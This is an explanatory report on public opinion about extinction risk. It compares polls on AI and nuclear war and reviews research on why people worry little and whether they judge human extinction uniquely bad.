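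Surveys give different answers on whether the public rates the danger higher than AI researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction or worse. In Rethink Priorities' poll, half of the public gave 15% or more, so the public looks somewhat more pessimistic, especially as the researchers could count disasters other than extinction. In the tournament, AI experts gave a slightly higher estimate (3%) than graduates (2%). Gruetzemacher and colleagues made the most direct comparison by asking voters and experts the same questions, and the voters were more pessimistic. But only 118 of the 8,000 experts they emailed completed the survey, and those who did may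 have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. All these estimates are about three years old or more, and researchers may think differently now.

### Are the numbers noise?

Set side by side, the surveys differ in almost every respect at once.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Wording | Time horizon | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Linked to the 2022 tournament | 912 college graduates | Chance of human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 2% |
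| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | US, 2,407 adults | Percentage likelihood that AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Mode 1%, median 15%, mean 26% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | US, 396 registered voters | Likelihood "that in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction" | 10–20 years | Existential outcomes less likely than economic or ethical harms |
| Roy Morgan | October 2025 | Australia, 3,543 adults | AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades" | 20 years | 25% yes |
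| YouGov for Yahoo | October 2025 | US, 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | None | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | US, 2,064 adults | Level of risk that AI could destroy humanity | "One day" | 63% at least moderate |

A sceptic could argue that most respondents have no opinion about extinction risk from AI, and that their estimates result from how pollsters ask the question. The strongest evidence for this view is the effect of the response scale. In the survey linked to the tournament, asking for answers in the form "1 in X" lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

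In a Rethink Priorities poll from April 2023, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely", but in its June poll only 13% would have put the chance at exactly zero. The April questions covered shorter periods, which explains part of the gap. Even so, many people who call extinction "not at all likely" must be willing to give it a chance of 1% or 5% when asked for a number.

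At the other end of the scale, some people who answer "likely" seem to mean a chance of 50% or less. If the 53% in Yahoo's poll had all meant a chance above 50%, the median American would put it above 50%, but Rethink Priorities' median was 15%. Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2025, but a shift that large would surely have shown up in YouGov's questions about concern, where the share of worried Americans was slightly lower in June 2025 than in April 2023.

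Differences due to the time horizon are reasonable, because a longer period gives extinction more time to happen. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, more than twice as many people called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10.

The time span a question covers can greatly change the answer. Suppose that in 2023 someone put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% and believed the risk was the same every year. The yearly risk would then be 1 − 0.85^(1/77), or about 0.2%. The total risk would be about 4% over twenty years and would pass 50% after about 330 years. The same person could tell Roy Morgan that there is no real risk within two decades, tell Rethink Priorities 15%, and tell YouGov that AI will probably destroy humanity eventually. Few respondents do this arithmetic, but it shows that very different answers can reflect the same belief rather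 than noise.

The effect of the wording is harder to judge because none of these pollsters randomly split a sample between "extinction" and "destroy humanity". The phrases differ in meaning, since many people would probably say that a catastrophe with a few scattered survivors had destroyed humanity, even though humans were not extinct. Journalists often ignore the difference. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the same poll as being about extinction.

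Respondents may not distinguish sharply between collapse and extinction. In the slider study, voters who thought one catastrophic outcome likely tended to think the others likely too. A general pessimism about AI probably influenced their answers about both collapse and extinction, though they could still have given the two different probabilities.

Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others how likely this was by given years. The first version implied a wait of 17 years and the second a wait of 34. When the researchers considered occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. A reasonable conclusion is that estimates from experts and the public alike have some value, but their exact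 level deserves little trust.

Rankings and trends can be informative even when the scale is flawed. If a slider that starts at zero lowers every answer by a similar amount, the answers still show which of two harms people consider more likely. Similarly, Roy Morgan's 25% may be a poor estimate of how many Australians take extinction seriously, but the rise from 20% in 2023 is more informative because the question stayed the same. With 1,000 or more respondents in the earlier survey, chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change.

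A survey that questioned the same people twice also gives direct evidence that attitudes to AI are more than guesses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers 1,241 US adults who answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July 2026. Their answers about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years correlated at 0.64 between the two rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was similar, at 0.66, for how often people used AI, which is a fact about their own lives.

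The survey could also detect shifts in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. None of the questions was about extinction, and people may be less consistent on a subject they think about less often. But if their general view of AI is this stable, their estimates of the chance of extinction are unlikely to be entirely random.

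Poll results from different years can be compared reliably only if respondents understand the question in the same way. In 2023 many respondents must have pictured a chatbot when they read "AI", and by the autumn of 2026 some were probably picturing agents that break into other companies' computers. If the numbers rise, people may have become more afraid of the same technology, or they may now have a different technology in mind. Repeating Roy Morgan's question and YouGov's October 2025 statement would still be a better way to find out whether the summer of 2026 made a difference than writing a new question, because pollsters had already asked both before the break-ins.

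## Nuclear war in opinion polls since 1945

Pollsters have asked Americans about the next war since before the first atomic bomb, but much of their evidence on nuclear war is indirect. For two decades they usually asked whether the United States would fight another world war within a given number of years, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that pollsters had asked versions of this question about 200 times since 1944.

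The answers are only a rough guide to how likely people thought nuclear war was. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) cites a 1983 review of polls by the psychologists Kramer, Kalick and Milburn, who found that 63% to 79% of Americans since 1946 had believed any major war would be nuclear. If 53% expected a world war and 63% thought any such war would be nuclear, the share who expected a nuclear war could be anywhere from 16% to 53%, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

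### From Hiroshima to the Cuban missile crisis

In 1945 most Americans credited the bomb with Japan's surrender, and 69% told Gallup that its development was a good thing. That share fell to 55% by 1947 and to 36% by 1998 (Moore, *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*). Expectations of another world war rose with each early Cold War crisis, including the Communist takeovers of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and China in 1949. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints a series of Gallup results that Smith first compiled for a 1988 report on nuclear anxiety.

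| Date | Context | Expected a world war within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1951 | Korean War | 76% |
| December 1954 | After the Korean War | 50% |
| August 1959 | A lull in the Cold War | 19% |
| July 1960 | After the U-2 spy plane incident | 47% |
| September 1961 | Berlin crisis | 53% |
| April 1963 | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis | 24% |

Smith describes these swings as changes in nuclear anxiety, but Gallup had asked about perceived likelihood, not concern.

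Changes in these expectations over time are still informative. Mueller compared war expectations between 1947 and 1963 with the amount of belligerent and conciliatory news on the front page of the *New York Times*. After he adjusted for the different time horizons in the questions, the news measures and a few other variables explained two-thirds of the remaining variation. He had much less trust in the level of expectation at any given time. When the Roper polling organisation let respondents in the mid-1940s answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" war, fewer people expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years when the question lacked that option.

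No national poll measured expectations of war at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The best substitute comes from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which re-interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November, after first interviewing them that spring. During the previous week, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, compared with just over a quarter in the spring. Yet 45% said the Cuban situation had reduced the chances of war with Russia, while 28% said it had increased them. About 12% had changed anything in their lives because of the crisis, and 4% had done anything related to safety or survival. More people called themselves very happy than in the spring (28% against 23%), and fewer had been thinking about death.

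Some of this calm was probably relief, because many of the interviews took place after the two governments reached a settlement on 28 October. Two communities also can't represent a country. But the results are hard to reconcile with the popular memory of a nation close to panic.

Even in these years, Americans could support protection against nuclear war without thinking it urgent. In 1960, 72% told Gallup they would favour a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. In January 1963, NORC asked which of eight issues facing the country was the least important, and 41% chose fallout shelters, the largest share for any issue.

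### The peak of the 1980s and the calmer 1990s

After 1963 pollsters almost stopped asking about world war. Protest also declined, and a history of the years from 1963 to 1980 is titled *From Activism to Apathy*. But the public's expectation of war did not fall as sharply. In a 1976 poll that Mueller cites, 43% of those asked about a "world war" expected the United States to fight one within ten years, and 57% of those asked simply about a "war" expected one in that time.

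Tension with the Soviet Union rose again around 1980, and pollsters began to ask about nuclear war by name. In April 1982, 48% of Americans told Gallup that the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 45% said it was unlikely. At the end of 1983, 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Some people who answered exactly 50% probably meant "don't know".

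The one major change Fiske found in four decades of public beliefs about nuclear war was that people became much more pessimistic about surviving it. Fiske reports that about 40% of Americans rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70% in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but few still believed this by the 1980s.

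By 1989, the share who saw at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years had dropped to 29%. In 1991, 28% thought a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years. That share rose to 37% in June 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

Many Americans still saw nuclear weapons as a danger after the Cold War. *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) found that a majority of 1,301 members of the public thought the new security environment had made nuclear war more likely. People's answers may have depended on which war they had in mind. In 1998 most Americans expected other countries to use nuclear weapons against each other within ten years, but 61% thought their own country was unlikely to be involved.

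### Expecting death but seldom worrying

In the early 1980s psychologists and survey researchers noticed that these beliefs seemed to have little effect on people's lives. Fiske drew on more than 50 studies to describe the typical American's beliefs, feelings and actions. People sampled in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. Most people did not expect to survive such a war. Fiske pointed out that, on the Pittsburgh figure, the average person was accepting roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, odds that would make a patient very upset if they came with a cancer diagnosis.

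Most Americans seldom thought about nuclear war, though they reported fear and sadness when an interviewer raised the subject. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined why many people who thought nuclear war probable and likely to kill them rarely mentioned it when asked to name the country's most important problem. Most people also did not write to their representatives, give money to antinuclear groups or even sign petitions.

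Most people do almost nothing about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear weapons is less puzzling than it seems and needs no special explanation unless they should have treated this issue differently. Fiske also warned her colleagues that researchers who worry about nuclear war can too easily assume that everyone else worries too and must be hiding it.

Fear of nuclear war may also have affected how much people saved. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money. People who doubt there will be a retirement to save for have less reason to save, but the comparison can't show that the fear caused the lower saving.

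### Numbing, powerlessness or distance

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, offered the most famous explanation for why people report little worry about nuclear war. He thought people protect themselves from unbearable knowledge by ceasing to feel anything about it, which he called psychic numbing. If he was right, low reported worry results from great fear.

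The evidence for numbing came mainly from therapists, some of whom described deep anxiety about nuclear war in their patients. But people who seek out a therapist, especially one known as a peace activist, are not typical of the public. The theory is also hard to test with a survey, because a respondent who has suppressed her fear gives the same answers as one who never felt much. A real crisis ought to bring out some of the hidden fear, but in the Illinois interviews of 1962, psychosomatic symptoms of stress were about as common as they had been in the spring. Among people whose drinking changed that week, however, most reported a change for the worse, which fits Lifton's account better.

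Another explanation is low efficacy: people who think they can't prevent a war have little reason to spend time trying, and perhaps little reason to dwell on it. The evidence for this explanation is stronger, because efficacy distinguishes those who acted from those who didn't, and activists and survivalists each took the kind of action they thought would work. Antinuclear activists believed that citizens working together could prevent nuclear war but that nobody could count on surviving one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought war was likely and impossible to prevent but survivable, and they reported little worry.

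Resignation could also make people calmer. A 1985 study identified "altruistic fatalists", who reported low anxiety even though they thought nuclear war was quite possible and could not be prevented. They believed they should meanwhile work for the good of humanity. Low concern in a poll can therefore come from people who have given up on preventing nuclear war as well as from people who think the danger is small. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 adults, similarly linked emotional responses to how likely people thought war was and whether they believed citizens' efforts could help, though its sample was too small and too well educated to support firm conclusions.

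These studies can't establish that a sense of efficacy leads to action, because joining a group and meeting other members may convince people that protest works. Many of the studies were also small and unpublished when Fiske reviewed them.

A simpler explanation is that nuclear war is remote from daily life. People have to think about rent and illness every week, but not about a war that has never happened. When interviewers asked what came to mind, people gave about twice as many abstract descriptions, such as "utter destruction", as concrete ones, and spoke more about ruined buildings than about injured people.

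In November 1983, millions watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had seen the film, so the publicity probably mattered more than the drama. They also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. The extra attention faded after several weeks. More than a dozen studies found no effect on policy preferences, and viewers did not start lobbying the government, although some called antinuclear groups for information. The film also did not change viewers' sense of efficacy. Powell notes that the film and the theory of nuclear winter, which reached the public at about the same time, did not make nuclear war seem more imminent.

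Distance explains why most people rarely worried, and low efficacy helps explain why they did little even when they were paying attention to the subject. Fiske's better-known 1987 article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, also emphasises salience and efficacy. Numbing may describe some people, but the survey results can be explained without it. Fiske also defended the inactive majority, arguing that it is not irrational for an ordinary person to get on with her life if she is right that her own protest would change nothing.

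Research since then has not settled the question. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 articles on the subject published since the end of the Cold War, most of which did not build on one another. The public still seems to give nuclear war little thought. In a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* found that most do not think about the risk. Campaigners have treated this as an obstacle, and the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) is about how to get people to care about disarmament.

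### What the freeze movement showed

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is a good test of whether fear prevents action. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and in November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot.

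In polls, 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. Most opposed a freeze by the United States alone. In December 1982 Congress refused President Reagan's request to begin producing the MX missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with this first defeat of a modern president over a major weapons programme. However, Congress only held up the money and did not cancel the missile.

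The studies that Fiske reviewed suggest that fear of nuclear war didn't stop Americans from taking action, at least if they thought campaigning could work. Activists sometimes reported more worry, anxiety and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. People who thought nuclear war both likely and terrible were also more willing to take part. Cause and effect are again uncertain, because campaigning can keep people both worried and hopeful.

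The activists were still a tiny fraction of the freeze's supporters, and the movement succeeded partly by giving everyone else something easy to do. Voting yes on a ballot takes a few minutes, and people need much less faith in their own influence to vote than to join an organisation. An interviewer who asked only about letters and donations would have counted most of those voters as inactive.

### Accepting war and accepting nuclear strikes

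Few pollsters have asked directly what risk of nuclear war people would tolerate. The closest Cold War equivalent came in the early 1960s, when Gallup asked Americans to choose between fighting an all-out nuclear war and living under communist rule. About four in five chose war, and about one in twenty chose communist rule.

The question offered no third option, and respondents could show patriotism without consequence. They could also choose war without expecting to die, since far fewer Americans rated their chances of survival as poor then than in the 1980s. *Public mood*, a 1984 *Foreign Affairs* article, reported that Americans had come to think their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Most still opposed communism, but they wanted to deal with the Soviet Union without confrontation.

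More recent experiments test whether Americans would approve of using nuclear weapons against an enemy that can't retaliate in kind. In the first influential one, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino told respondents that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the military could destroy the site with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied between groups of respondents.

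| Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Preferred the nuclear strike |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 45% | 51% |

Most people preferred a conventional weapon when it worked as well as a nuclear one, but many switched to the nuclear weapon when it was more effective. The researchers concluded that few Americans hold a nuclear taboo, meaning a rule against using nuclear weapons whatever the advantage.

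In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino posed a choice modeled on the one President Truman faced in 1945. Respondents read that Iran had attacked an American ship, that the United States had invaded and that the invasion had stalled. The president could continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or try to shock Iran into surrender by destroying a city.

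Among respondents told that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56% preferred it to the ground war, compared with 48% when it would kill two million. Support was 67% for conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000. Using nuclear rather than conventional weapons therefore lowered support by 11 points, slightly more than the eight-point drop from killing twenty times as many people. Offering a diplomatic compromise lowered support for the nuclear strike to about 40%.

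Later studies showed that support depends on what respondents are thinking about when they answer. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) varied the Iran experiment and argued that the original had understated how much Americans care about protecting civilians. In *Still Taboo?*, Koch and Wells found less support among people who had read vivid descriptions of what a nuclear strike does. However, Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that the British, French and Israeli publics also showed considerable support for nuclear strikes. In experiments before and after Russia invaded Ukraine, American military officers and strategists were much more reluctant than the public to support using nuclear weapons, and members of the public who knew or cared more about these weapons were closer to the officers' view.

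In all of these experiments, respondents considered killing foreigners with nuclear weapons in a war that their own country would survive. The results don't show that people would tolerate a risk of extinction, because someone who would destroy a city to save 20,000 soldiers might still refuse any risk of ending humanity.

### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

The blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, because large regions would contain few targets. The argument that extinction is possible depends mainly on nuclear winter. In 1983, scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for months or longer and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests.

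Scientists disagree about how much cities would burn in a nuclear war, how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and how long it would stay there. Rain can't wash soot out at that height. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Other modellers, including a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory that studied a smaller war between India and Pakistan, have found much less soot and little cooling. Even five billion deaths would leave survivors, and extinction would require something further, such as every surviving community failing to feed itself.

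Most of the public has heard little about nuclear winter. In January 2023 Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. 3.2% of the Britons and 7.5% of the Americans said they knew about nuclear winter from current media or culture. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s. Ingram showed half the sample graphics on the effects of nuclear winter, followed by invented news of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Support for nuclear retaliation was lower among people who had seen the graphics, by 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain.

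Many people who tell pollsters that nuclear war could end humanity probably have in mind the images of total destruction that Americans were already describing in the 1950s. Few are likely to be basing their answer on detailed knowledge of how soot from a nuclear war would affect harvests.

### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and its nuclear threats, brought the subject back into the news. In a survey of 2,538 US adults that November, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 69% were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war in the next five years. This was eight points more than a year earlier and the highest figure since the survey began in 2018. Most of the increase was in the share who were extremely concerned, which rose from 26% to 33%.

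Americans also consider nuclear war about as likely as they did in the 1980s. In November 2025 YouGov asked Americans whether their country would get into a nuclear war within ten years, almost the same question Gallup asked during the Cold War.

| Date | Pollster | Thought a US nuclear war likely within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1982 | Gallup | 48% |
| 1991 | Gallup | 28% |
| June 1998 | Gallup | 37% |
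| November 2025 | YouGov | 46% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Gallup's 1998 poll used a random telephone sample and YouGov uses an opt-in online panel. The two-point difference between 1982 and 2025 is too small to be meaningful. The rise since the 1990s, however, is hard to dismiss. Opinion has also become partisan. In 2025, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought such a war likely, whereas Fiske found little difference by political ideology in the 1980s. Some Democrats may have been expressing distrust of President Trump. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025), 69% in the same poll said that nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous.

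European polls mostly ask about world war. In May 2025 YouGov found that between 41% and 55% of people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States thought a world war was likely within five to ten years, according to Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear*. Public First, polling for Politico, asked about the next five years, then asked again less than a year later. The US and British results below come from Politis' *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years*, and the French and German ones from Liberty Times' *近半美國人認為 第三次世界大戰很可能在2031年爆發* (2026).

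| Country | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 38% | 46% |
| Britain | 30% | 43% |
| France | 32% | 43% |
| Germany | – | 23% |

(The figures are the shares who thought a world war likely within five years. A dash marks a result that the article does not give.)

The polls had about 2,000 respondents in each country, so the rises are far too large to be chance. Ross (2026), in *Western countries see World War III coming*, wrote that people in four of the five countries polled considered a world war more likely than not. Fewer than half called it likely in the United States, Britain and France, so this can only mean that more people called it likely than unlikely. The German result is puzzling because YouGov had found at least 41% of Germans expecting a world war nine months earlier, almost twice Public First's 23%. YouGov's longer time horizon explains at most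 part of the gap.

In the same poll, at least a third of people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada thought somebody was likely to use nuclear weapons in war within five years, according to 24 Kanal's *Часу залишилося обмаль*. A single weapon used on a battlefield would count, so this is a much lower threshold than a nuclear war between great powers.

Americans still favour limits on nuclear weapons by wide margins, as they did during the freeze campaign. Before the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media commissioned a poll of 1,000 registered voters. In it, 72% said that removing all limits on the two countries' arsenals would make the United States less secure. Among Trump's voters, 85% wanted him to accept Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for at least another year.

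Many Americans do not know which countries have nuclear weapons. In late July 2026, during the American war with Iran, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 US adult citizens which countries possess them. Only 77% identified the United States and 75% Russia, while 34% identified Pakistan and 33% France. Yet 72% were at least somewhat concerned about Pakistan having nuclear weapons, so many of the concerned respondents did not know that it already had them.

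## Whether people think extinction would be bad: the Oxford experiments

Pollsters who ask about AI and nuclear war usually assume that people would regard human extinction as bad. The Oxford researchers Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that assumption in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They also examined whether people think extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

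### How many people call extinction bad

In Study 1, 143 of 183 Americans (78%) called human extinction "bad" rather than "not bad". Participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (a mean of 6.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they have a moral obligation to do so (5.69).

The other 22%, or 40 people, answered "not bad", which could mean that they thought extinction would be good, thought it would be neutral or weren't sure. Some may have pictured a painless end, or a religious one followed by something better. Others may have answered carelessly, although the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. At least some of the 40 saw some need to prevent extinction. If all of them had answered "not at all" to that question and everyone else had given the top score, the mean would have been at most 5.7.

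In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Respondents | Bad | Neither | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, July 2022 | 185 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, March 2024 | 251 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

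In every sample, more than twice as many people chose "neither" as chose "good", so most of the 22% in the Oxford study were probably neutral too. Only 12 to 17 people per sample chose "good", and many of them may have answered carelessly.

Not all of the neutral answers were firm. In the 2024 survey, the same people then rated how bad extinction would be from 1 to 7, and 74% gave a score above the midpoint, although only 66% had just called it bad. So at least 8% scored it above the midpoint after declining to call it bad. The second question may have influenced their answers, since it offered no way to call extinction good. Respondents also thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

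### Parfit's three outcomes

A person can think extinction terrible and still think it only slightly worse than a disaster that kills most people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and only extinction would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert writes in a blog post called *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that this prediction was often discussed but nobody had tested it.

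The Oxford team changed the three outcomes slightly:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

The researchers dropped "peace" because the word has pleasant associations, and "nuclear war" because the cause did not matter to the question. They lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

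Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked A best and C worst then said whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the difference between B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

By deaths alone, the first step is four times as large as the second. Someone can consistently choose the second only by giving weight to something besides deaths, such as humanity's future. Let N be the number of people alive now and F the value of humanity's future, measured in present lives. If the survivors of B eventually recover, the second step is worse when

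0.2N + F > 0.8N, which means F > 0.6N.

In a world of eight billion people, the future would have to be worth more than 4.8 billion present lives. With Parfit's 99%, the threshold would be about 7.8 billion, so the Oxford version makes it easier to agree with him. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives, about two million times the 4.8 billion. Anyone who accepts that estimate and gives future lives even a thousandth of the weight of present ones should choose the second step.

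### Few people find extinction uniquely bad

The researchers asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked A best and C worst.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The three outcomes above | 23% | 19% |
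| Sterilisation | The catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Long-term prompt | The control text, plus a reminder that humanity could recover from B but not from C | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | If humanity survives, it has a very long future without war, crime or depression | 77% | 67% |

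Parfit predicted the public's answer correctly. In both countries, about four in five people in the control group thought the first step was worse.

Every other version raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Only the sterilisation version in the American sample did not differ significantly from the control (P = 0.059). If sterilisation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. In the two countries combined, the share was 39% for sterilisation and 22% for the control, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

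Some of the paper's test statistics seem to be misprints. It reports a chi-squared value of 8.82 for the zebra comparison in both countries, but the value calculated from the British counts is about 20, which makes the British result stronger than reported.

Schubert and colleagues think people choose the first step because they feel for the victims and forget about the long run. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken the feeling for victims, and the reminder was meant to make people consider the long run. The zebra version worked less well than one might expect. Of the people who answered about zebras, 56% of Britons and 65% of Americans still thought losing the first 80% was worse than losing the last 20%, even though people often value a species for its own sake. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 74% of Americans supported scientists' efforts to stop animal species from going extinct.

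The sterilisation version is harder to interpret because it changes more than the number of deaths. If everyone is sterile, the last generation grows old with nobody younger to look after it, a harm to living people that partial sterilisation would not cause. The utopia version also adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers expected from a reminder to think about the long term, with those words in bold type.

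The follow-up question also excluded everyone who gave a different ranking, which was 44 of 257 people in the British control group. Some had probably misread the instructions, while others may have thought it better for everyone to die at once than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. If everyone excluded is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who did find it uniquely bad is 19% in the control group and 67% in the utopia group, so the exclusions don't explain the pattern.

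The samples weren't representative. Only 35% of the British participants were women, and the average age in both countries was about 37. The exact percentages are therefore a less reliable guide to the two populations than the differences between versions are.

### Students and people who work on extinction risk

The team repeated the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. In the control group, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, somewhat more than among the public. In the utopia group, 77% did, the same as in the British sample. But a third of the students in the control group did not give the expected ranking, so they were not asked the second question.

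For Study 3, Schubert and colleagues recruited people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members think the best way is to prevent extinction. The researchers kept only respondents who named reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, as their most important cause. After further exclusions, 71 people remained. Among them, 86% of those who answered the control version and 95% of those who answered the utopia version judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

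The paper suggests that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. Being active in these groups may also lead people to the judgement, since members have probably come across Parfit's argument and learned the answer. The 86% figure is rough because only 28 people answered the follow-up question in the control version, but the gap between them and the public is far too large to be due to chance.

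### Indifference, or concern for the people who die

The data show that most people care whether humanity survives, even though most don't consider extinction uniquely bad. Besides the 78% who called extinction bad in Study 1, 83% of Britons and 88% of Americans in the control groups ranked everyone's death as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. But most of them did not think that the last fifth of the deaths, together with the loss of the future, was worse than the first four-fifths.

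Judging the first step to be worse than the second can be a reasoned position. On what philosophers call the person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who die lose the rest of their lives, but people who would have been born later lose nothing, because they never exist. In a world of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, so the first is much worse. Extinction is still an immense harm on this view, and the deaths of eight billion people are reason enough to prevent it. A defender can also allow that the last people would suffer from knowing that nobody will continue their work, but that suffering would have to outweigh the 4.8 billion additional deaths in the first step to make the second step worse.

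Those who value future generations reply that a happy life is good even if nobody would have missed it. They often point out that most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would know nothing but agony. If future misery counts against creating someone, they argue, it is odd if future happiness counts for nothing. Defenders of the person-affecting view answer that the cases differ because the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born has none.

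Parfit raised another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up resources in a way that leaves people 200 years from now much poorer. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would have led to different people being alive. If the poorer people's lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, since without it they would never have existed. A strict person-affecting view then can't explain why the policy was wrong. Some defenders amend the view so that whoever lives in the future has a claim to a decent life. Under the amended view, the policy can be wrong, but a future without people still involves no loss.

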